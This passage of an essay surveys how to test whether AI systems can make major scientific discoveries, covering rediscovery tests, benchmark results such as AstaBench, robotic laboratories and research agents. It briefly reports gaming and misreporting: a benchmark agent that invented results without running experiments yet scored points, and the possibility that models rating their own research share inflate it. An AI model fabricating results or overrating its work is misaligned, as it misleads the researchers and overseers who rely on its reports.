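If a model answers that starlight bends and that spacetime is curved, it contributes only a short deduction about light, because the question already contained the rest of the answer. It would also not have produced the equations, which took Einstein three more years.

In a neutral prompt, the examiner might list the laws of physics accepted in 1911 with the relevant observations, and ask which laws physicists should replace, if any. This gives almost no hint of the expected answer. However, a system might then reasonably work on atoms or heat radiation, where the evidence against the old physics was much stronger. It could do excellent research and still fail the test because the examiner was looking for a theory of gravity.

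Testers can easily give hints by accident. The Einstein Test proposal's example of neutral guidance is asking a system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But time dilation is a prediction of special relativity that nobody had observed before 1905, so a system given this problem would already know that time can pass at different rates.

Hindsight also affects which question seems natural. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Djajadikerta notes that many physicists still believed in the ether and concluded that something was hiding its effects. Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink by just enough to cancel the signal. A physicist of the 1890s would therefore have asked what was hiding the ether's effects. An examiner today would be more likely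 to ask why light has the same speed for every observer, but that question already assumes part of Einstein's answer.

Examiners can account for how much a prompt gives away by writing a series of prompts, from neutral to leading, and reporting how many hints a system needs. Historians of science could write the prompts from letters and papers of the period. Examiners could also use physics students who have never studied relativity as a comparison group. If the students can answer the leading prompt, a model that answers it has not done anything remarkable.

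### Lenient judges

The judge knows the right answer, so may read it into a response that doesn't contain it. Suppose a model with a cut-off of 1900 writes that light might "act in separate impulses". A generous judge could call this the photon, although people had suggested since Newton's time that light consists of particles. Einstein made the much more specific claim that the energy of each packet is proportional to the light's frequency, and used it to predict how the energy of the electrons that light knocks out of a metal should vary with the light's colour.

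The same problem arises with gravity and light. A model that said the Sun's gravity bends starlight would seem to have discovered something important, but the German astronomer Johann von Soldner had calculated such an effect from Newton's theory at the start of the nineteenth century. In general relativity, light that just grazes the Sun turns by

4*GM* / (*c*²*R*) ≈ 1.75 arcseconds,

where *M* and *R* are the Sun's mass and radius. Soldner's method gives half of this, and so did Einstein's own calculation of 1911. A strict judge would therefore ask for the number, along with the 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit. The two together would be strong evidence that a system had the right theory, whichever route it had taken.

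A blind test would catch vaguer cases. The examiners could give judges a model's answer and a list of ten discoveries, and ask which discovery the answer describes. If the question was about the photon and the judges can't tell that from the answer, the answer is too vague to count. The system should also have to choose one answer to submit before anyone compares it with the right one, as with Albert's theories of its invented worlds.

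### What a pass or a failure would prove

If a historical model derived general relativity, we should first suspect that later text had leaked into its training data. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has one chance in 10,000 of working out the theory by reasoning and one chance in 100 of piecing it together from leaked text. A success is then about 100 times as likely to come from the leak. While historical models are this weak, success would be stronger evidence of contamination than of reasoning ability. To change that conclusion, the developers would have to search the training text for anything related to the theory, remove it, retrain the model and get the same result.

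A clean pass from a neutral prompt would show that a language model can invent a new physical principle, at least in the 1906 version of the test, and would refute the claim that it needs a body to do so. It would not show how often the system succeeds, or whether it can choose which problem to work on, since the examiners chose one they knew had a solution.

One failure would prove very little, even with a much stronger model, because a model may be very good without matching the best person in the world. Thousands of physicists could read the same journals as Einstein in 1911, and almost none of them came close to his theory. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) makes a similar comparison with chess, where perhaps half a dozen people could have beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997, as the computer Deep Blue did.

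Repeated failures are more informative than a single failure. If a system attempts 40 discoveries and makes none of them, its success rate is probably below about 7%, because a system with a 7.2% chance each time would fail all 40 only about one time in 20. This calculation assumes the discoveries are independent and equally difficult, which they would not be, but it shows why a test needs many discoveries and not just the most famous one.

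### A version that could be run now

Researchers could start with existing historical models and choose discoveries much easier than general relativity. For each discovery, the most useful addition would be a second model whose cut-off falls after it. The earlier and later models could be GPT-1900 and GPT-1905 for Planck's quantum hypothesis of December 1900, and GPT-1905 and TypewriterLM for the photon.

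If the later model can't explain the discovery despite being trained on text about it, the earlier model's failure isn't evidence about its ability to discover. If the later model can explain it and the earlier one can't, the difference is a fair measure of what the earlier model would have had to invent. The comparison isn't perfect, since GPT-1905 also had nearly twice as much training text as GPT-1900. Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cut-off. Developers could get closer by training a series of models on the same collection of text, extending it by a few years each time. Liu trained three small models this way, each with 294 million parameters and each in about four hours on a single chip.

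The test should also include some reported effects that turned out not to exist. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays. Dozens of scientists then claimed to have seen it, but it didn't exist. A system that produces an exciting theory for every question will sometimes match a real discovery, but it will also explain N-rays. If it reports discovering 6 out of 40 real effects and 5 out of 40 false ones, it has shown almost no ability to tell the two apart.

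This method would be sound, but present historical models would probably score low on it. To learn about the strongest systems, examiners have to use discoveries made after those systems' training ended. *InquiTree* (2026) does something similar. It turns 30 research papers into tasks for AI agents and compares results on papers published before and after each model's cut-off. The agents did worse on the later papers, and *InquiTree* concludes that present models are good at finding and combining knowledge but can't yet drive discovery independently. The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because some of the cut-off dates were estimates and, with so few papers, the later ones might have been harder.

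Results that laboratories have obtained but not yet published would be a better source of test problems, as in the CASP contest for protein structures. A laboratory with a surprising finding could give the system everything the laboratory knew before the decisive experiment, withhold the result, and let the system request further measurements. The system could search the whole scientific literature, because the answer would not be in it. Examiners could run this test on today's best models, using findings from dozens of laboratories. However, most of the findings would be modest, and it might take decades to learn which of them were Nobel-level.

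## Choosing the problem and recognising an important result

Examiners who design hidden-law worlds and rediscovery tests have already picked a problem with an answer worth finding. Working scientists have to pick their own problems and notice which of their results matter. Several laureates think AI will fall short at these tasks.

Stefan Hell told Grove that people had come very close to Nobel-winning discoveries without recognising their importance. He compared them to the Vikings, who reached America nearly 500 years before Columbus and reported what they had found, but "the world didn't change". An AI system could likewise list a cure among thousands of candidates, but no patient would benefit until someone identified it.

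Omar Yaghi expects the hard part of research to become asking the right questions, including which materials are worth turning into something people use. In the past, a chemist who made a material with a remarkable property could open up a field and win a Nobel Prize. If AI produces such materials in bulk, making one will no longer be much of an achievement.

### Wolf's straight-A student

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks AI models are too obedient. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he recalls being a straight-A student who could predict the exam questions, and then a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks developers are building language models with the same weakness, and that science needs a "B student" who questions what everyone else accepts, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the Earth goes round the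 Sun.

Wolf's other main example is CRISPR. He says biologists knew it as a bacterial immune system for 25 years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. The delay was much shorter, since experiments confirmed its role in immunity only in 2007, five years before the gene-editing paper. But it's still a good example of seeing a new use for something familiar.

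Some of Wolf's essay is out of date. He wrote that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, and models have since settled open conjectures in mathematics. But he also predicted that they would soon produce elegant proofs, and argued that these would not count as paradigm shifts because someone else had posed the question. He says the same of "move 37", a famous move that DeepMind's AlphaGo program played against a Go champion in 2016. The move was a brilliant answer to a question set by the rules of Go, whereas an Einstein-level breakthrough would be more like inventing Go.

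The Nobel committees don't require a paradigm shift, so an AI system could make a Nobel-level discovery by answering a question researchers already ask, such as what causes Alzheimer's disease. It would still have to choose a promising approach and recognise the answer.

### Four objections to autonomous AI scientists

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that more computing power and better software around the models will not be enough to produce an autonomous scientist. They accept that AI is useful as a "co-scientist" and don't dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where checking is easy. Their four objections concern the natural sciences.

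AI systems need a number to optimise, so people tend to use them on problems that have one. For example, a system searching for solid electrolytes, the materials that carry ions between a battery's electrodes, can optimise how well a material conducts. Whether a factory could make the material cheaply may matter more, but it is harder to score. Bisht and colleagues' main evidence for this tendency is a study showing that scientists who use AI cluster around topics with plenty of data. The study supports their point about how people use AI, but it doesn't show which problems an AI scientist would choose for itself.

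**Missing failures and craft.** Scientific papers mostly report what worked. They leave out the materials that several laboratories tried and abandoned, and craft knowledge such as which reagents vary between suppliers. The evidence for this objection is strong, at least in chemistry. Felix Strieth-Kalthoff's team trained models on tens of thousands of published reactions, but they could not predict reaction results usefully. Their average errors were 15% or more, against about 5% for models trained on systematically varied experiments. When the team gave a model's training data the same bias towards successes as the published record, the correlation between its predictions and the real results fell from 0.78 to 0.49. An AI scientist with its own laboratory could record its own failures, but craft knowledge is harder to supply because experienced researchers often can't put it into words.

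Developers usually train models on people's preferences between answers, and this training favours familiar answers. Bisht and colleagues think a model would probably have dismissed the diffraction pattern that led Dan Shechtman to discover quasicrystals in 1982, because accepted theory ruled it out. Shechtman's colleagues also dismissed it, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years later. Bisht and colleagues argue that scientists as a group correct such mistakes because they disagree with one another, whereas AI models tend to agree.

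To test this, they gave 12 models from four companies the text of 102 papers in materials science and biology. They asked each model ten times to propose a new hypothesis extending each paper. A program then rated how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the materials papers, pairs of hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, and pairs from different companies' models averaged 0.64. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised this to only 3.6, compared with 6.5 for ten hypotheses about ten different papers.

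Consulting several models therefore adds little variety, but the experiment can't show that preference training is the cause, because the team didn't test the same models before that training. The team also didn't ask human scientists for hypotheses, so we can't tell whether ten experts would have done better than 3.6. Telling every model to start from a gap or open question identified in the paper probably also made the answers more alike.

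**Invalid benchmarks.** A high score may not reflect the ability a test is supposed to measure. In one study that Bisht and colleagues cite, models got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays. Bisht and colleagues also object that most benchmarks ask for a single answer, whereas research takes many steps. This is less true now that ARC-AGI-3 and ARIA's invented worlds require long series of experiments, though neither tests how well a model chooses a problem.

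### Research ideas before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si's team at Stanford asked 79 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to rate research ideas without knowing their source. Experts wrote 49 of the ideas, a language model generated another 49, and an expert selected 49 more from the model's output. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model's ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas scored 4.84.

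Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether the ideas worked. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea, 19 from experts and 24 from the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers about the results. 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing which ideas came from the model.

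| Score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. They also ended slightly lower, but with only 43 projects, that final gap could be due to chance.

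The reviewers' scores before the work was done were mostly a poor guide to the scores afterwards. Among the model's ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that a system has good scientific taste just because experts like its proposals.

The study is limited evidence about present systems. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, and all the ideas came from one field and had to be feasible within three months. The researchers had to keep the core method of each idea, whereas in ordinary research they could have changed a method that wasn't working.

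Rating ideas one at a time can also hide how alike they are. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared whole sets of ideas from models and human researchers, sorting them by how they framed a gap in knowledge and what they would contribute. The models' ideas covered a much narrower range.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, ran a much larger survey in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave 26 models the puzzle and background from recent preprints, but not the hypotheses, and asked the preprints' authors to rate five of the models' hypotheses. They received usable ratings from 6,749 scientists, about one for every 18 preprints.

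Models trained to reason explored a wider range of hypotheses than those that answer immediately, though the comparison between reasoning models and people was inconclusive. Every model was less likely than the scientists to propose a null hypothesis (that one thing has no effect on another). Confirming one can be valuable because it may end a popular but mistaken line of research.

The scientists' own preferences were cautious. Their willingness to adopt an idea depended more than twice as much on how likely it seemed to be true as on how novel it seemed. They also favoured ideas that resembled their own. They would probably rate ideas from Wolf's B student poorly.

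Bao and colleagues also tested whether AI models could judge the hypotheses. Existing language models' ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists' ratings, never above 0.35. The team then trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. Given two hypotheses that a biologist had rated, it picked the one the biologist had found more novel 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human reviewers of conference submissions agreed with one another on 61% of pairs, but the comparison is loose because they were judging submissions, not single hypotheses. A more serious limitation is that the model learned to predict scientists' opinions of an idea, which Si's results show can differ widely from how the idea turns out.

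### Whether AI narrows science

Walter Gilbert worries that researchers guided by language models will converge on the same questions. A young scientist at the Lindau meeting said some of her peers felt pressure to test AI-generated hypotheses instead of pursuing riskier ideas.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for signs that AI narrows the range of topics scientists study. They examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. The team used a program that represents each paper as a point, with similar papers close together, and measured how far samples of papers spread out. By this measure, papers that used AI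 covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than papers that didn't. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers citing the same non-AI paper, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular topics without building on each other's results.

The amount of available data seemed to be a major reason why AI papers clustered around certain topics, while funding and a topic's earlier impact had almost no connection with the clustering. If data does have this effect, AI draws researchers away from questions with little data, such as the origins of natural phenomena.

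The study is good evidence that AI papers cluster, but weaker evidence that AI makes science narrower. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, so papers that use electron microscopes might look more alike than papers that don't. A comparison with other methods would show how much of the 4.63% is specific to AI. Most of the study covers the decades before ChatGPT, when scientists used AI mainly to analyse data, so we can learn little from it about agents that propose their own questions.

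In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion from over a million papers. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, defined as a combination of novelty and citations. Those that applied existing AI tools did best at combining existing knowledge in new ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem did better at introducing new terms.

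The two findings are compatible. If fifty teams apply the same new tool to the same database, each paper may contain an unusual combination of ideas, but together the papers will cover a narrow range of topics. The creativity measure may also overstate how creative AI papers are, because work on a fashionable subject attracts citations whether or not it is important.

Bao and colleagues found another sign of narrowing. Papers in medicine and social science had become more likely to report a null result in their abstracts, but the trend reversed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The team attributes the reversal to language models, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. James Evans of the University of Chicago co-wrote both this study and the one in *Nature*, so the two studies are not independent.

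### A test using sealed forecasts

A judge could test whether a system can choose good problems by asking it which open questions will pay off:

1. Specialists list open questions in a field and define success for each, for example that two laboratories confirm an answer within three years and five others build on it.
2. The system and a panel of experts with no stake in it each estimate the chance that each question will succeed.
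3. A third party keeps the forecasts sealed, so that nobody can revise them and they can't influence what researchers work on.
4. After three years, people who haven't seen the forecasts decide which questions succeeded.

The judge can then calculate each forecaster's Brier score,

*B* = average of (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the question succeeded and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Here is an invented example with five questions, including a simple forecaster who knows only that about one question in five succeeds.

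| Question | Succeeded? | System | Experts | Simple forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| B | No | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| C | No | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D | No | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| E | No | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Brier score | | 0.048 | 0.134 | 0.160 |

The system wins easily, and the experts do only slightly better than the simple forecaster. But if B had succeeded instead of A, the system would have scored 0.208 and the experts 0.094. A real test would therefore need at least dozens of questions.

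The Brier score is also a poor measure when success is very rare, as it is for Nobel-level discoveries. If one of 100 questions succeeds, a system that gives every question a 0% chance scores 0.01, close to a perfect 0, without identifying the successful one. A judge could instead ask each forecaster to pick the five most promising questions. Someone choosing at random would include the successful one 5% of the time.

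The accuracy of forecasts also depends on what other people decide to study. A question that everyone ignores will not succeed, so a system could score well by favouring popular questions and lose points for backing the kind of neglected question Wolf values. To avoid this, a funder could ask the system and the experts to write questions, then pay researchers to pursue a random selection from both lists without telling them who wrote each question. This would cost much more, but it would also test whether the system can ask good questions, not just rank other people's.

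A judge could get a first result without waiting three years by testing a model whose training ended in 2023. The model could make forecasts about questions that were open then, provided it had no access to later information. The same method works for testing whether a model recognises important results, using findings that were new in 2023 instead of open questions.

Bisht and colleagues propose a public register where AI scientists would have to file each hypothesis before testing it. Software could file the hypotheses automatically. The register would preserve failed hypotheses and show how many attempts preceded each success.

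### Training better judgement

Training on failed experiments has the most evidence behind it. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a model trained on one laboratory's failed attempts outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenites, a family of crystals. In a 2025 study by Alessandra Toniato's team, a model correctly predicted 52.9% of reactions in one family. Further training on 22 successful reactions raised this to 54.9%, while a method that also used 748 artificial examples of failure raised it to 58.6%. With 220 successes, however, training on the successes alone worked better. Failures therefore seem most useful when successes are scarce, as they are in a new field. But both studies concerned reaction outcomes, and neither tested whether a model became better at choosing questions.

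Another remedy is to preserve a wider range of ideas. Some researchers have changed preference training so that a model reflects the full spread of people's opinions. Bisht and colleagues suggest using this method with many expert raters but report no test of it on scientific hypotheses. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute suggests that funders reward research in areas with little data, which would change scientists' incentives but not the models.

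*The Thrill of Surprise*, from the University of Chicago, calls for AI systems "tuned to surprise", and Bao and colleagues want systems driven to seek out anomalies, though they didn't build one. A simple reward for surprise would draw a system to random noise from a faulty detector, which is always surprising but contains nothing to learn. Schmidhuber's reward for progress in compression avoids this problem, because random noise can't be compressed. But a system with that reward could still spend years getting steadily better at predicting how the pipes in its laboratory vibrate, without discovering anything important.

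## Carrying a research project from question to result

A system that has chosen a good question still has to plan a study, run it, analyse the data and write up the result. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) splits this work into six stages, from reviewing the literature to producing a full paper, and compares more than 50 systems from 2022 to 2025. Most did well at two or three stages and were weak at the others.

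AI can be far faster than people at a single step of a research project. Gabe Gomes told Scientific American that an unreleased version of his chemistry agent, Coscientist, took half an hour to work out a transition state, the short-lived arrangement of atoms partway through a reaction. The same problem had taken him more than a year as a graduate student. But a project has many steps, and a serious mistake at one of them can invalidate all the work that follows.

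### The study of 57 agents

In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI tested 57 agents on AstaBench, a collection of more than 2,400 problems in understanding the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying out whole projects. Scientific American reported that the agents completed specific tasks about 70% of the time but whole projects only 1% of the time.

Both figures need correcting. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best agents completed an average of about 70% of the required steps within whole projects. The 70% is not a success rate on separate tasks, where the best scores ranged from 34% for data analysis to 91% for finding the biomedical paper that answers a question. The best agents also completed every step in up to 5% of projects, not 1%. Each of the two sets of test projects contains 40, so 5% is two projects. The 1% may come from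 an early version of the paper, which Ai2 stopped maintaining, according to Ai2's *AstaBench* (2025). Agents still did most of the steps and almost never finished a project, so the correction hardly changes the conclusion.

In the harder set, a language model proposed each project after studying highly cited papers on language processing, and experts checked that the project was valid and feasible. The agent doesn't choose the question, because it is given a hypothesis, the variables, the comparisons to make and the measurements to take. It then writes and runs the experiments, all of which are software, and submits a report, its code and its data. An AI judge marks these against a checklist of 8 to 17 items, and the score is the average share of items completed.

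### How small failures add up

If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all succeed is *pⁿ*. When *p* is 70%, that chance is about 3% for 10 steps and 1% for 13.

| Success at each step | All 10 steps | All 13 steps | All 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 51% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 88% | 61% |

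Raising the success rate at each step from 70% to 95% makes a 13-step project about 50 times as likely to succeed. Progress on whole projects can therefore look sudden even when progress on the steps is gradual. For the longer projects in the last column, even a system that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail at two in five.

Real errors are not independent, because one fault often causes several others. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, describe a project in which their agent had to compare how well two older language models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, extracted medication details from clinical text. The agent couldn't access either model, so it failed six of the 13 items. When failures cluster in one project like this, more of the other projects can be flawless without changing the average score. In the extreme case, where a single event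 decides whether every step in a project works, an average score of 70% means that 70% of projects are flawless.

Differences in difficulty have the opposite effect. Two steps that each succeed 70% of the time both succeed 49% of the time, but a 90% step and a 50% step, which have the same average, both succeed only 45% of the time. Qiushi completed 82.1% of its checklist items, which averaged 12.7 per project, so the simple formula predicts about three perfect projects out of 40, and Qiushi had four. The two effects may have roughly cancelled out, though four projects are too few to be sure.

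The formula also leaves out repair. If an agent that succeeds at 70% of steps notices and fixes half of its failures, its success rate rises to 85% per step, and its chance of completing 13 steps rises from 1% to 12%. An unnoticed error is more dangerous, because the later steps can all work properly and still produce a false result.

### Newer scores on whole projects

Li and colleagues, who built Qiushi Engine at Zhejiang University, compared it with other entries on Ai2's leaderboard for the harder projects on 4 September 2026. ReAct is a simple general-purpose agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Asta v0 is Ai2's specialised research agent.

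| Agent | Model | Checklist items completed | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiushi Engine | DeepSeek V4 Pro preview | 81.6% | $15.21 |
| ReAct | Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.5% | $11.45 |
| ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.2% | $5.56 |
| Asta v0 | Several, from 2025 | 56.8% | $14.49 |
| ReAct | GPT-5.5 | 38.8% | $1.97 |

Qiushi completed every item in 10% of the projects, up from about 3% for the best agents in the original study.

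Scores from before and after spring 2026 are not comparable, because Ai2 had to replace the AI judge. *AstaBench update* (2026) says the new judge is stricter about invented results and placeholder code. Asta v0's score fell from 67.3% to 56.8% under the new judge. The old judge was clearly too lenient. Bragg and colleagues included an agent, Faker, that made up its results without running any experiments, and it scored 25.4% on the harder projects and 39.2% on the simpler ones.

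GPT-5.5 is the clearest example of skill at single steps not carrying over to whole projects. In Ai2's tests of April 2026, it led the other new models at coding and data analysis, and narrowly at understanding the literature, but it did much worse than Claude Opus 4.7 on whole projects. Part of the gap may be due to the judge, which is itself a Claude model, or to GPT-5.5 stopping sooner, since it spent about a sixth as much on each project.

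Bias towards Claude can't explain Qiushi's lead, since Qiushi ran on a DeepSeek model. But Qiushi used its own tools and computing environment, and its operators chose a working mode for each project. Its code is closed, so outsiders can't check how much each of these contributed to its lead.

Qiushi most often lost marks for leaving out statistical tests or not repeating an experiment, which happened in 16 of the 40 projects. In eight, it left out tests that remove or vary one part of a method to see whether that part matters. Each omission lost it only an item or two, but such omissions are serious in research because without these tests a scientist can't tell a real effect from luck.

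An agent can get a perfect score even when its idea fails. In one of Qiushi's four perfect projects, the agent built a model to recognise emotions in dialogue. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, varied between 0 and 0.066 depending on its random starting values. The agent reported this honestly and received full marks. This is a sensible way to mark research, since careful negative results are useful, but the score measures whether an agent completed the work rather than whether it discovered anything.

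Newer models also have trouble with long analyses. Edison Scientific gives agents the raw data behind published papers in computational biology and uses a program to compare their results with the originals. The highest average score in October 2026 was 0.523, from Gemini 4 Argon, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.515. Performance also varies by field. Terminal-Bench reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 31.4% of the mathematical sciences tasks in version 0.1 of Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks for agents, but only 14.8% of the engineering tasks.

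### Adam, Eve and robotic laboratories

The robot scientist Adam completed the cycle of hypothesis and experiment years before modern language models existed. It looked for the genes that encode yeast's "orphan" enzymes, whose genes were unknown. Adam stored what biologists knew about yeast as statements in formal logic and used them to work out which genes might be responsible. It then chose experiments that would separate the competing hypotheses. Its robots grew yeast strains lacking a suspected gene, with and without particular nutrients, and measured their growth. Adam used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis.

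Ross King's team reported in *Science* in 2009 that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about which genes encode 13 orphan enzymes. In one case, it concluded that three genes encode an enzyme involved in making lysine, one of the building blocks of proteins, and the team confirmed this by hand. The finding was new and correct but minor, and Adam could only look for links between genes and enzymes.

Eve, which screened drugs, used a learning program to predict which compounds were most likely to work. Its robots tested some of them, and the program used the results to choose the next batch. Eve could find a useful compound this way without a theory of why it worked. King traces today's "self-driving laboratories" to this design. In these laboratories, software repeatedly chooses an experiment, translates it into instructions for the equipment, analyses the measurements and updates its model. Recent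 examples include A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials; SAMPLE, which designs and tests proteins; and Fast-Cat, which maps the trade-offs between goals for a catalyst.

According to King, by August 2026 these laboratories were increasingly using language-model agents to operate software and read protocols, so they needed less special programming. Using agents also made errors more damaging, because a wrong command can break an instrument or waste scarce material. Other agents, including Google's Co-Scientist and a biology system called Robin, proposed hypotheses and experiments but had no fully automated way to carry them out. People still usually chose the field, the instruments, the goal and the permitted actions. That puts most robotic laboratories at about level 3 on King's ladder of autonomy, where a system chooses its own experiments within a fixed question.

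Physical experiments can also fail in ways that AstaBench's software projects don't. The software may translate a good design into the wrong instructions, or a robot may spill the sample even with the right instructions. A system that doesn't notice the error could reject a correct hypothesis. King therefore lists being able to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment among the requirements for greater autonomy.

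### Sakana's AI Scientist

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist to automate machine-learning research. It generates an idea, writes and runs the code, analyses the results, writes a paper and simulates a peer review. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, which covers the company's March 2026 article in *Nature*, reports that one of the system's papers passed the first round of peer review for a leading AI conference. Almost a third of the human-written papers failed that round.

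A paper written by Sakana's system passed review at a conference workshop, which shows that a system can produce a paper that reviewers consider competent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main programme. Sakana's staff had also picked three of the system's papers to submit, and only one passed. If 70% of human papers pass, at most one of three equally good papers would pass about 22% of the time, so the result can't show whether the system's papers were worse than the human ones.

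Reviewers usually judge a paper by reading it and don't rerun the experiments, so they could miss a mistake in the code. AstaBench is stricter, since its judge compares the report with the code and data. Passing review is also weak evidence that a result is important. King thinks systems of this kind produce mostly incremental insights, because they start from existing machine-learning code and modify it.

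### Results that experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues used tougher judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol.

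The agents couldn't have copied published answers, and the judges knew the problems very well. Both are advantages over ordinary peer review. But the judges may have been too hard on approaches that differed from their own, and two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat working code as evidence of good research, because an agent can write correct programs and still run an experiment that doesn't answer the question.

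### The companies' own measures

AI companies also measure how much of their own research their models do. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. But Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, so fewer than half of all attempted tasks of that length succeeded without help. This is closest to level 2 on King's ladder, where a system links several tasks and people step in repeatedly.

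Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so they could inflate the figure by overrating their contribution. The figure also doesn't measure a model's share of the important ideas, because a model could lead hundreds of routine experiments while people made the few decisions that mattered.

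These figures are good evidence that AI is taking on more research work inside the companies, but they are less informative about science elsewhere. AI research is mostly done on computers, where an agent can run a test, see that it failed and try again within minutes, while a biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow. Jack Clark of Anthropic told The Economist that AI systems would be fully capable of developing better AI systems by 2028, but such a system could still be poor at running a biology laboratory.

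### Meta-reasoning

The meta-reasoning that Yolanda Gil wants AI scientists to have could fix two kinds of failure in Qiushi's records. In one project the agent took 75 steps, 22 of them logged as repairs, and still hadn't done the repeated runs the project required. A system with better judgement might have switched to a simpler design while it had time. In another project the agent stopped after 13 steps with half the checklist undone, although it had steps left.

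Qiushi already does a basic form of meta-reasoning. It regularly reviews its plans and checks its results, and it logged an average of between four and five attempts to wrap up per project. Projects in which repairs made up a larger share of the steps tended to score slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.24, but with 40 projects, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their records can't show whether repair caused the better scores. Gil's diagnosis is therefore plausible, but it hasn't yet been tested by having the same model attempt the same projects with and without meta-reasoning.

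### Lasting memory

An agent that forgets why it rejected an approach may try it again, and one that loses track of its evidence may report something it never found. King proposes a scientific memory that records competing hypotheses, the probability of each, the source of every result, and the experiments that failed.

Suppose a system thinks there is a 40% chance that a certain gene produces an enzyme. If it does, removing the gene should slow the yeast's growth in 80% of experiments. If it doesn't, growth will slow in only 10%, by accident. The first experiment shows slow growth, which raises the probability to

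(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 84%.

The second experiment shows normal growth, which lowers the probability of the hypothesis to 54%. A system that kept only the latest result would go from its original 40% to 13% and probably drop the hypothesis. With both results in memory, it would treat the question as open and run a third experiment.

The best evidence that memory helps is that GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning. But that memory covered only a single game, and ARIA's Albert gained little from advice carried over from earlier runs.

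Qiushi has a memory much like the one King describes. After each substantive step, it records its findings, unresolved questions and next steps so that later agents can continue the work. Qiushi also has the highest score on the leaderboard, but Li and colleagues didn't test it without the memory, so the score doesn't show how much the memory helped.

### Combining neural networks with logic

Language models can produce reasoning that sounds right but is invalid. King wants to combine them with formal logic, mathematics and probability. The language model would read papers and suggest hypotheses, while the formal parts would derive their consequences, check for contradictions, and reject any protocol that broke a safety rule or needed equipment the laboratory didn't have.

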